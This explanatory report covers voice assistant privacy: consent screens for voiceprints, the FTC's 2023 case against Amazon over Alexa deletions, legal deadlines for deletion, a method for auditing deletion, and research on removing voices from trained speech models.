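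| "We will keep it until you delete it, or until the assistant has gone 12 months without recognising you." | BIPA: stated duration. Also within the Illinois and Colorado time limits |
| "We will never sell it or use it for advertising." | BIPA: no profit from the data |
| "Example Cloud stores it for us. We will give it to nobody else unless the law requires us to." | BIPA: consent to disclosure |
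| "The assistant also works without a voiceprint. You can choose your profile in the app instead." | GDPR: a real alternative. Colorado: no refusal of service |
| "You can delete your voiceprint at any time in Settings, under Voice." | GDPR: consent as easy to withdraw as to give |
| "Read our policy on keeping and destroying voiceprints." (link) | BIPA: public retention policy |
| "If this is a child's voice, a parent or guardian must complete this screen." (opens a check that the adult is the parent) | BIPA: release from an authorised representative. COPPA: parental consent |
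| "I agree that Example Company may make, store and use my voiceprint as described here." (space for a typed name, then "I agree" and "No, thanks" in buttons of equal size) | BIPA: written release with an electronic signature. GDPR: explicit and freely given consent |

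## Deleting recordings, transcripts and voiceprints

A company that promises to delete voiceprints on request has to know where it put every copy. Recordings and transcripts tend to spread further than voiceprints, because engineers copy them into other systems to fix faults, test new features and train models. In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping transcripts of Alexa recordings that it had deleted at users' request.

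### Where the copies are

Even a request to set a timer can leave data in several places. The last column of this table is based on what Amazon tells its customers.

| Place | What it may hold | What happens when an Alexa user deletes their history |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker or phone | Settings, temporary files and, on some products, voiceprints | May remain |
| Audio store | The recording | Amazon deletes it |
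| Transcript store | The text of the request | Amazon deletes it |
| Activity records | Reminders, orders, searches and notes | Amazon may keep them |
| Feedback records | The text of a chat that the user reported or marked with a thumbs-down | Amazon keeps a copy |
| Reviewers' copies | Samples of audio or text | Not explained |
| Logs and backups | Copies of almost anything above | Not explained |
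| Outside developers | The text of requests to their Alexa apps, and sometimes a number that distinguishes one household member from another | The developer may keep it |
| Voice model | The voiceprint and any training phrases | Usually needs a separate deletion |
| De-identified copies | Data that Amazon has unlinked from the account | May remain |

Some copies are easy to miss. Someone who has changed their account's default marketplace, for example after moving from Britain to the United States, must delete their Alexa history separately in each marketplace. When a customer speaks to Alexa in the Amazon Shopping app, Amazon automatically deletes the audio but keeps the transcript until the customer deletes it. Deleting a document shared with Alexa+ may leave behind a summary or text that Alexa extracted from it. Users cannot delete a Voice Comment, a recorded message to a radio or podcast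 host, after sending it.

### A procedure that reaches all of them

If the audio record contains the only link to a transcript, a company that deletes the audio first may never find the transcript. It can avoid this by giving each request an identifier, attaching that identifier to every copy, and keeping an index of where the copies are until it has deleted them all.

1. **Record the request.** Confirm that the person may make it, then note the date, the period it covers and the kinds of data.
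2. **Block further use.** Stop reviewers, training software and the assistant itself from reading the data, and pause any feature that learns voices from conversation. Amazon warns that it may still use data to personalise Alexa while a deletion is under way, which this step would prevent.
3. **Find the copies.** Look up the identifiers in the index, then search for stray copies by account and date. Include contractors and outside developers, and ask them to delete theirs.
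4. **Delete what the company made from the audio, then the audio.** Start with the voiceprint, transcripts, notes and summaries. Delete the index entries last.
5. **Clear the devices.** Send the command to every speaker and phone on the account. A device that is offline must receive it when it reconnects.
6. **Deal with backups.** Removing one record from a backup is often impractical, so the company should let backups expire on a short, fixed schedule. It also needs a list of deleted identifiers, containing no speech, to apply to any backup that it restores. Alternatively, it can encrypt each user's data with a separate key and destroy the key, including any backup of it.
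7. **Check and report.** Search every store again and retry any deletion that failed. Then tell the user what is gone, what remains and why, and when the last backup will expire.

### The US case against Amazon

The Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the FTC on 31 May 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon told Alexa users that they could delete their voice recordings "one by one, all at once", or automatically, but until mid-2019 it deleted only the audio. It kept transcripts in "residual data stores", where it could use them to improve its products. When a user chose "delete recording", the play button and the text disappeared from the screen, so the user had good reason to think that both the audio and the transcript were gone.

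The case ended without a trial, but a letter from Amazon supports this allegation. An Amazon vice president wrote to Senator Chris Coons on 28 June 2019 that the company removed deleted transcripts from its main storage systems but was still working on removing them from others, Android Authority reported. Amazon did not disclose this on the screen where users pressed the delete button.

The complaint also concerned children under 13, more than 800,000 of whom had their own Alexa profiles containing their names, birth dates and genders. Amazon kept their recordings indefinitely unless a parent deleted them, even if a child had not used the profile for years. Amazon said it kept the recordings to answer requests, let parents review them and improve speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping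 recordings forever. This is a persuasive objection to unlimited storage, but it does not establish how long would be reasonable.

Advocacy groups complained to the FTC about the children's Echo in 2019. In a video they made, a child told the speaker to remember her walnut allergy, and an adult later tried to delete everything the child had told it. When the child asked what Alexa remembered, it still mentioned walnuts, according to Courthouse News. This may be because Alexa kept such "memories" separately from recordings and transcripts. The government's case followed that complaint, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023).

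The complaint's best evidence about failed repairs concerns location data from the Alexa phone app, not voice data. Amazon discovered in February 2018 that users' deletion requests were not removing copies in secondary storage. It recorded the problem as corrected that October, found in April 2019 that it was not, and took corrective action in September 2019. It then found more deletion errors that same month, twice in 2020, in February 2021 and in early 2022. The FTC said Amazon had never told the affected users. Even with its resources, Amazon needed four years to make one kind of deletion work, which is a good reason to keep testing after a repair.

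Keeping data also exposed it to more people. Between August 2018 and September 2019, about 30,000 employees could open Alexa users' recordings, and roughly half had no business reason to. The complaint does not say how many employees opened recordings.

Amazon disputed the FTC's claims and denied breaking the law. It also said it had discussed its approach to children's privacy law with the FTC before launching the children's version of Alexa. That may show good faith, but it does not mean the FTC approved unlimited storage. Amazon said users had control because they could choose not to save recordings or transcripts and could delete recordings by voice. Its current pages describe both options more narrowly. Amazon keeps transcripts for 30 days even if the user does not save audio, and according to its *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, spoken deletion does not work with Alexa+ or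 on devices in children's mode.

### What the order requires

Judge Tana Lin signed the settlement on 19 July 2023. Amazon paid $25 million, without admitting or denying the allegations, under the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2023). The penalty comes to about $31 for each child's profile. Amazon takes in $25 million about every 35 minutes, based on the annual revenue of more than $380 billion stated in the complaint, so the order's continuing duties probably matter more than the penalty.

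- **Requests.** Amazon must delete a user's recordings and related transcripts when the user asks through one of its deletion tools, and all of a child's personal information when a parent asks. It may not then use the data to build or improve products.
- **Unused profiles.** It must identify children's profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete the child's information within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child returns.
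- **Honesty.** It may not misrepresent how long it keeps voice data, who can see it or how users can delete it. It must publish an explanation in the Alexa FAQs or somewhere equally prominent.
- **Proof.** For ten years, a vice president must certify each year that Amazon is complying. Amazon must also keep records of deletion requests and its responses.

The order does not specify how many days Amazon has to carry out a user's request. It excludes recordings and transcripts that Amazon cannot reasonably link to other personal information, so data that Amazon effectively de-identifies can fall outside it. The order's privacy programme, which requires yearly testing of safeguards for 20 years, covers only location data.

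Amazon has put at least some of this into practice. Its *Add or Remove a Child Profile* confirms that Amazon automatically removes profiles unused for more than 18 months. The FAQs list names, settings and watch history among the data Amazon removes, but that list does not mention voice recordings, so an auditor should check those separately. The FTC's case page lists the case as pending and shows no later finding on compliance. Amazon must send its yearly certifications to the FTC but does not have to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how well the new deletion process works.

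### Deadlines and exceptions

| Law | What triggers deletion | Deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | A request, if for example the company no longer needs the data or the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis applies | Without undue delay; the company must report what it has done within one month, or three for complex or numerous requests | Legal duties, legal claims, free expression, some research |
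| California Consumer Privacy Act | A request to delete data that the business collected from the person | Acknowledge within 10 business days and respond within 45 days, or 90 with notice | Completing a transaction, security, legal duties, some expected internal uses, household data |
| COPPA (US, under 13) | A parent's request, or the end of the purpose | No fixed number of days; the company must publish its own time limit | None that allows indefinite storage |
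| BIPA (Illinois) | The end of the original purpose, or three years since the person's last interaction with the company | Whichever comes first | A valid warrant or subpoena |

The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, but a company can refuse if it still has a valid reason to keep the data. A company that erases data it has shared must tell the recipients, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. California has a similar rule covering the company's contractors and buyers of the data. A company that deletes the data from its live systems within four weeks will normally meet both laws' maximum deadlines.

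California's regulations let a business delay deleting data from a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it for a commercial purpose. In advice based on the Amazon case, the FTC tells companies covered by COPPA to delete files in backups and separate databases as well. Applying the FTC's stricter standard to everyone is simplest, because a family's recordings are rarely easy to separate into adults' and children's.

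COPPA also requires companies to delete children's data even when nobody asks. Under the eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, a company may keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose it was collected for. The amended Rule expressly forbids keeping the data indefinitely. The company must also have a written policy that states why it collects children's data, the business need for keeping it and when it will be deleted. This policy must appear in the company's online privacy notice.

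Amazon's *Children's Privacy Disclosure* (2026), updated on the day of the compliance deadline, says only that Amazon keeps children's data as long as its stated purposes require, as the law permits or requires, or as it tells parents elsewhere. This sets no time limit and would not satisfy the Rule by itself, though Amazon may publish a more specific limit elsewhere. The disclosure does state clearly that without a parent's permission, Amazon may process a child's voice for certain services but will not store the recording.

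BIPA gives people no formal procedure for requesting deletion. But if someone turns off voice recognition, the company has usually finished with the voiceprint and should destroy it then, without waiting three years.

### Requests that are hard to carry out

A dinner guest whose remark an Echo recorded has no account to search. Under the GDPR, a company that cannot identify him in its data does not have to erase anything until he supplies enough information to find the recording. The company should ask for the date, time and address rather than a voice sample, which it would have to turn into a voiceprint of someone who wants it to hold less data. It can then block playback of any recording from those minutes before it contacts the host, so that its inquiry doesn't prompt the host to listen. It has to check with the household because otherwise a stranger who knew the address could get other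 people's recordings erased.

Even people who live together can disagree about what to delete from a shared recording history. Alexa lets the account holder filter recordings by device or profile, but one recording may contain two voices, and one person may want to keep it as evidence while the other wants it deleted. California law does not settle such disputes because it excludes "household data" from the right to deletion without defining the phrase. In the EU, if a company no longer needs the data but a person needs it for a legal claim, that person can ask the company to restrict its use instead of erasing it. A company could let each adult delete recordings that contain only their own voice, and give the other speaker a short period to object before it deletes a recording of both.

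A **legal hold** suspends deletion because the data may be evidence. US courts expect a company to preserve relevant records once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, so a suit over accidental recordings may require it to keep the recordings that users want deleted. The company should copy only the records the case needs into separate storage, restrict access to people handling the case, and delete the copy when the hold ends. It should tell users about the delay unless a court forbids it. Outside litigation, many rules require companies to keep certain records for a set period, as De Mooy, Jerome and Kasschau (2017) point out. Such a rule might justify keeping the receipt for a voice purchase, but seldom the audio.

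If a company deletes a voiceprint but keeps the recordings, software that regenerates all voice models from stored audio could recreate it by mistake. Saying "Learn my voice" is also enough to start adding a voice, according to Amazon's *Create an Alexa Voice ID*. The company should therefore save a "do not rebuild" flag, which needs no voice data, and make every program that rebuilds voice models check it. If the person later wants recognition again, the company should treat this as a new collection and ask for a new release.

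Nobody asks for the data in an **unused account** to be deleted. Throwing away an Echo leaves its recordings in Amazon's cloud. The 18-month limits on unused voice IDs and children's profiles do not cover adults' recordings, which have no limit unless the user sets one. A builder can apply the children's rule to everyone by warning the account holder after 18 months without use and deleting the data 30 days later. A shorter period would be safer for audio that nobody has played.

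### A deletion test

An auditor can record recognisable phrases in a test account, delete some of them and check for any remaining traces of the deleted ones. Consenting adults should supply the voices, and the phrases should contain no real personal information.

1. **Write down the promise.** Save the privacy terms, settings, software version and stated deletion period. Amazon gives no fixed period for ordinary requests, so set checks for one day, one week, 30 days and 90 days, and add the legal deadline that applies.

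2. **Plant the phrases.** Use odd combinations of common words, such as "purple ladder breakfast", which a speech recogniser can transcribe and nobody will say by chance. Use a different phrase for each route: an ordinary request, an accidental recording, a follow-up, a reminder, a note, an outside developer's app, the shopping app and a feedback report. If one phrase survives, the auditor will know where it entered.

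3. **Confirm that they arrived.** Find each phrase in the app's history, then request a copy of the account's data and find it there. A phrase that was never visible cannot show that deletion worked. Leave a few phrases undeleted as controls.

4. **Enrol two people.** Ask the assistant who is speaking 20 times in each voice. Later, delete only one voiceprint. The second person is necessary because an assistant with a single profile might attribute every request to it.

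5. **Delete by every available method.** Test single items, a date range, the whole history, automatic deletion and a request to customer service on separate accounts. Record the exact time of each request and any confirmation.

6. **Look again.** At each check, inspect the app's history, request another data export and ask the assistant what it remembers. Repeat the 20 recognition attempts in both voices. If it never recognises the deleted voice, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its chance of doing so is below about 14% per attempt, assuming the attempts are independent.

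7. **Search inside, if the company allows it.** Look for each phrase and identifier in the audio and transcript stores, logs, review queues, training sets and contractors' systems. Restore an old backup in a separate system to check that the deleted records do not come back. Then switch off one store during a deletion and see whether the software retries when the store returns.

Amazon warns that an export may include data while the deletion is still running, so a leftover phrase on the second day does not prove that the deletion failed. If the phrase is still there after 90 days, it needs an explanation. A remaining reminder or note may be a disclosed exception, which the auditor should report separately from an error.

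The test needs more phrases to find rarer faults. If a fraction p of deletions fails at random, n phrases will reveal at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When 1% of deletions fail, 100 phrases have a 63% chance of revealing a failure, and about 300 have a 95% chance. If a fault affects every deletion in one store, a single phrase in that store is enough to find it, as long as the auditor can search there. Amazon's location errors returned after apparent repairs, so the company should repeat the test after every major software change.

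An outsider could easily have missed the transcript failure in the 2023 case, because the text had disappeared from the app and a data export would have revealed it only if the export drew on the secondary stores. Outsiders also cannot inspect backups, reviewers' files or de-identified copies. The FTC argued in its complaint that customers had "no way of determining" whether Amazon had fully carried out their requests. Regulators can check more. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed the FTC to pose as a customer and to demand documents and interviews, so it could plant test phrases and then ask to see Amazon's records of what happened to them.

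### The household's version

- **Save evidence first.** Copy any recording you may need for a complaint, a court case or your own safety.
- **Delete the Alexa voiceprint.** In the Alexa app, choose More > Settings > Your Profile and Family > Your Profile > Voice ID > Delete Voice ID, according to Amazon's *Delete an Alexa Voice ID*.
- **Delete recordings and transcripts.** Choose More > Alexa Privacy > Review Voice History, which Amazon also calls Review Alexa History. Select a date range, device or profile, then delete individual chats or all of them.
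- **Limit future storage.** Choose More > Alexa Privacy > Manage Your Alexa Data > Voice and Typed Requests, then pick a deletion period or "Don't save".
- **Check what Alexa remembers.** Review notes and shared documents under More > Alexa Privacy, because deleting the history does not remove them.
- **Delete a child's data.** Use Amazon's Manage Parental Consent page or contact customer service and ask for all the child's personal information, including transcripts.
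- **Treat Google speakers and phones separately.** Delete the speaker's Home History and the phone's Gemini activity, and remove Voice Match too. Google's help page on managing Gemini for Home activity covers the speaker's history.
- **Clear Siri on every device.** Deleting Siri and Dictation history removes the requests associated with that device from Apple's servers, so repeat it on each device you use. Leave the option to share audio with Apple off.
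- **Look again after a month.** If anything is still there, request a copy of your data and complain in writing, giving the date on which you deleted it.

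## Removing a deleted voice from trained models

Deleting every copy of a recording does not remove its effect on a model the company has already trained on it. In the Alexa case, the FTC alleged that Amazon had improved its Alexa algorithm using recordings it should have deleted. Training runs recordings through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. One recording shifts many weights slightly, and later recordings shift the same weights again. No part of the finished model corresponds to that one recording, so the company has no specific part to delete.

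### What a model keeps of one voice

A speech recogniser only has to identify words, but it also picks up traces of the voices in its training data. A speaker recogniser tends to represent the people in its training data more distinctly than strangers, though enrolling a voice does not by itself add it to that data. A text-to-speech model can expose the most because it can speak in a person's voice.

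Attackers can recover some training speech as text. Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024), in *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, replaced names in about 1,000 training sentences with noise, such as café chatter, and had a speech recogniser transcribe them. It produced the exact missing name in about 1.5% of the sentences, although the network had originally learned from audio without transcripts. It never did so for sentences outside its training data. An earlier attack they cite recovered 11.8% of names from a recogniser trained on audio and transcripts together. Both attacks recover words rather than the sound of a voice, and the attacker must already know the rest of the sentence. Adding noise and short silences to the training audio cut the success rate to 0.3% or less without making the recogniser less accurate.

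A membership test checks only whether a person's speech was in the training set. The result can itself be sensitive, for example if everyone in the set was a patient with the same illness.

| Model tested | Training speakers detected | Other people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser (Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features*) | Up to 15% | 1% |
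| Speaker recognisers (Chen, Zhang and Song (2023), in *SLMIA-SR*) | 10% on average | 0.1% |
| Voice generator adapted to a small set of speakers (Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Whispers*) | 85% | 1% |

Teixeira and colleagues tried to identify training speakers by looking for voices that the recogniser handled unusually well. Their detector was right about 80% of the time at best, against 50% by chance. It was just as accurate when they built it using a separate recogniser of the same design, but reached only 75% at best when the design was different. Chen and colleagues tested each person with ten clips, none from the training set. On their figures, a positive result is about 100 times as likely for a training speaker as for anyone else. However, the test misses nine in ten training speakers, so a negative result is only weak evidence that a person's voice wasn't used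 in training.

Cai and colleagues gave the generator a recording and its transcript, had it generate the same words, and measured how closely the generated voice matched the original. They needed only three clips per person and no access to the model's weights. The 85% figure is for one generator, CosyVoice2, which they had adapted using 5,000 short recordings. A commercial assistant is trained on far more people, so each person probably leaves a weaker trace.

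### Five options and their costs

| Option | Cost of one deletion | What remains in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recording out of training | Almost none | Nothing |
| Block certain outputs | No training, but a check on every use | Everything |
| Machine unlearning | From a short training run to hundreds of hours | Possibly some traces |
| Retrain one part of the model | A fraction of full training | Nothing, if no other part used the recording |
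| Retrain the whole model | Full training | Nothing |

Keeping recordings out of training is the only option that gets cheaper as more people ask for deletion. A company can ask for separate permission to train on recordings, rely on paid volunteers where possible, and hold new recordings for 90 days so that early deletion requests arrive before the recordings are used. It also needs a list of the recordings used to train each version of each model. Yelovets, in *When a voice becomes data* (2026), draws a similar lesson from the voiceprint lawsuits, where companies fare better if they can document what happened to voice data from collection to deletion.

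Full retraining is less wasteful if the company already replaces its models regularly, because it can leave deleted recordings out of the next version and tell users how long that will take. It then has to retire the old version everywhere, including on speakers in people's homes. It must also replace any smaller model that engineers trained to imitate the old one, since that model may retain traces of the deleted recordings.

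### Training in parts

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper form of retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). Adapted to a voice assistant, it has four steps.

1. Assign each household at random to one of 20 groups, and keep all its recordings in that group.
2. Train a separate recogniser on each group, adding the recordings in ten batches and saving a copy of the weights before each batch.
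3. To transcribe a request, run all 20 recognisers and combine their answers.
4. When a household asks for deletion, erase its recordings, return to the copy saved before its batch, and retrain that one recogniser from there.

If training on everything costs $100,000, each recogniser costs $5,000, or $500 per batch. A household is equally likely to be in any batch, so the company has to repeat 5.5 batches on average, which costs $2,750.

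The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Requests from 30 households in the same month will affect about 16 of the 20 groups (20 × (1 − 0.95³⁰) = 15.7), and retraining those from scratch would cost about $79,000. With 100 requests, almost every group is affected. Training in parts therefore suits a hospital dictation system with a few deletions a year much better than an assistant with millions of users. It also means running 20 recognisers on every utterance, each trained on a twentieth of the data and probably making more mistakes as a result. If all 20 started from one pretrained network, that network must not have been trained on the household's recordings either.

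### Unlearning a speaker in a speech recogniser

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on keyword spotting and speaker identification in which speech was significantly harder to unlearn than text.

Ok, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, trained a recogniser on 100 people from VCTK, a collection of English sentences read aloud, and then tried to make it forget five of them. They found that the sixth layer of the network held much of the information about who was speaking. Their method pushes the five speakers' embeddings in that layer away from the centre of each person's cluster, while training continues on the other 95. For comparison, they trained a second recogniser without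 the five speakers' recordings.

| Recogniser | Words wrong, the five speakers | Words wrong, people never in training | Membership test on the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.90% | 7.69% | 60.1% |
| Trained without the five | 11.05% | 7.06% | 52.7% |
| Original, trained further on the other 95 | 8.58% | 6.36% | 60.5% |
| Original, trained to make errors on the five | 99.61% | 6.57% | 64.4% |
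| New method | 9.55% | 7.30% | 52.6% |

Further training on other people's speech did not remove the five voices from the recogniser. Training it to fail on those voices made it useless to the five speakers and made their presence in the training data easier to detect. The new method reduced the membership test's success to the level seen with a recogniser never trained on the five voices, with little loss of accuracy. Even when removal works, the recogniser understands the person who asked for it slightly less well, because it no longer benefits from training on their voice.

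In the table, the original gap in the membership test is modest, at 60.1% against 52.7%. Ok and colleagues also report 75% against 52% for the sixth layer alone, but do not explain how the two sets of figures relate. In the earliest layers, the test scored above 80% even on the recogniser that was never trained on the five speakers, so there it must have detected something other than memorised training data. Unlearning also made the remaining 95 speakers easier to detect, raising their score from 70.4% to 74.8%. The method needs recordings of the people the model is meant to forget, so a company would have to run it before deleting the audio.

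Researchers also disagree about what forgetting should mean. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) tries to make a speech recogniser transcribe one person badly, because some people may want this for privacy. That might suit someone worried about surveillance, but it would penalise customers who delete their data and want to keep using their voice assistant.

Low accuracy can also be a misleading sign of deletion in speaker recognition. *QR-Erase* (2026) reduced a large model's accuracy at naming the speaker of certain forgotten clips from 94.4% to 15.7%, while keeping 86.3% accuracy on the clips it was meant to retain. But a model that had never trained on the forgotten clips could still have recognised the speakers from their other recordings. A sharp drop therefore shows only that the model changed, and it might reveal which clips someone had deleted.

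### Stopping a voice generator from copying someone

Removing a person's recordings from the training data does almost nothing to stop a modern voice generator from imitating them. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on VoiceBox, a generator that can copy a voice from a three-second sample. The test tried to remove ten people who had each supplied about 20 minutes of the 50,000 hours of training recordings. Retraining from scratch without their recordings lowered the similarity between the copies and the real voices only from 0.708 to 0.687. The generator had learned to copy voices in general, so it could copy these ten even though they were not in its training data.

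Kim and colleagues therefore trained VoiceBox to respond to a sample of any of the ten voices by speaking in a random voice, as it does when it has no sample. Similarity fell to 0.169, about the level for two different people. Listeners' similarity ratings fell from 4.44 to 1.28. The method also worked on a person whose voice had not been in the training data.

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, applied the same method to another generator, F5-TTS, and got a much weaker result after 430 hours of training on two graphics processors. Their own method requires no training. It works while the generator is speaking, subtracting the part of the internal signal that distinguishes the blocked person from an average of other speakers. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, retrained part of a third generator, StyleTTS2,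 to replace blocked voices with permitted ones, and tested it with up to 100 people.

| Experiment | People blocked | Similarity to blocked voices, before and after | Similarity to permitted voices, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, VoiceBox | 10 | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| The same method, rerun by Lee and colleagues on F5-TTS | 10 | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |
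| Lee and colleagues, own method | 10 | 0.657 → 0.477 | 0.678, unchanged |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, StyleTTS2 | 1 | 0.88 → 0.77 | 0.87 → 0.88 |
| Same | 15 | 0.88 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Same | 100 | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.87 → 0.83 |

Scores can be compared only within a study, because the models and tests differ between studies. A harsher version of the StyleTTS2 method cut similarity to 0.48 for one person, but the speech it produced from that person's samples sounded less natural and had nearly three times as many transcription errors. With 100 people blocked, it lowered similarity only to 0.72.

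Lertpetchpun and colleagues also measured whether the replacement voice resembled anyone else on the blocked list. It usually did, with a top similarity of 0.91 or more. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model remembers those voices, because among 100 people, someone will usually sound like the replacement. A perfect filter that always substituted a permitted person's voice scored just as badly.

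A real filter, which rejects samples resembling a blocked voice before they reach the generator, did worse. At its default threshold, similarity to permitted voices fell from 0.87 to 0.63, which suggests it was replacing nearly everyone's voice. Requiring a closer match would spare more permitted voices but let more blocked ones through. Anyone who can download the model can also remove the filter.

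The blocking method by Lee and colleagues keeps speaker embeddings of people who have opted out, so those people have to give the company something close to a voiceprint to stop it from copying their voices. Kim and colleagues say that blocking one person could also deny the service to others who sound similar. An assistant can avoid both problems by speaking only in a few licensed voices and accepting no voice samples from users.

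### What the law requires

The Amazon order bans using deleted voice data to build or improve products, so Amazon must exclude deleted recordings from future training. The FTC's summary of the order does not mention destroying or retraining models already trained on such recordings.

The FTC has gone further in other cases. Its settlement with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, announced the same day as the Alexa settlement, required Ring to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to destroy face recognition models built on users' pictures. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data the company had collected from children without their parents' permission. These orders bind only the companies concerned and punish unlawful collection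 or use. They do not establish that a company must retrain its models after every ordinary deletion request.

In Europe, the duty to remove a deleted voice from a trained model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, states that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, a company has to show that the likelihood of extracting a person's data from it, or obtaining the data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. The Board expects companies to test this with known attacks, including membership tests. A generator that reveals 85% of its training speakers would have difficulty passing.

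The opinion says that regulators can fine a company that trained a model unlawfully, restrict the model's use, or order the company to erase the data. If less drastic measures are not enough, they can order it to erase the model. The opinion does not prescribe an unlearning method, so a company has to prove that the one it chooses works. Ok and colleagues' comparison with a retrained model is good evidence, but it requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. A company could make the comparison once on a smaller model and then run membership tests on the full one.

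### The Chicago suits over training data

Nine technology companies face proposed class actions in federal court in Chicago over recordings they allegedly used to train voice AI. They are Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The plaintiffs are journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators, including the Chicago journalist Carol Marin and the Pulitzer Prize winners Yohance Lacour and Alison Flowers, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026). The law firm Loevy & Loevy represents them.

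The plaintiffs allege that the companies took biometric information from their recordings without the notice and consent that BIPA requires. They also rely on laws against consumer fraud and the unauthorised use of a person's identity, but the suits do not focus on copyright. The suits differ from the disputes over Alexa's voice ID because these plaintiffs need not have used any of the companies' products. They published their voices for people to listen to, and the companies could not have asked for their consent through an enrolment screen.

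The companies mainly argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that anyone used their recordings. Apple's lawyers say the plaintiffs allege only that the recordings are available on the internet. Meta calls the claims against it incorrect and says it tells people how it uses their data. By 4 August 2026, Google and Meta had asked judges to dismiss narrators' suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). On 21 August the nine cases were before seven judges, and Apple had asked the court to assign them all to one. The American Bazaar reported no ruling on whether the cases can proceed.

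Apple's objection is hard for an outsider to answer, because companies seldom publish lists of their training recordings. A membership test could help, and Cai and colleagues designed theirs partly for public figures who suspect that someone has used their voices. But they tested it on generators adapted to a small group of speakers, and it may be much less reliable for a model trained on millions of voices. The companies' own training records would be better evidence, but the plaintiffs can probably get those only if their claims survive the motions to dismiss. Even if the plaintiffs proved that a company used the recordings, the two sides would still dispute whether training a model on a voice amounts to collecting a voiceprint.
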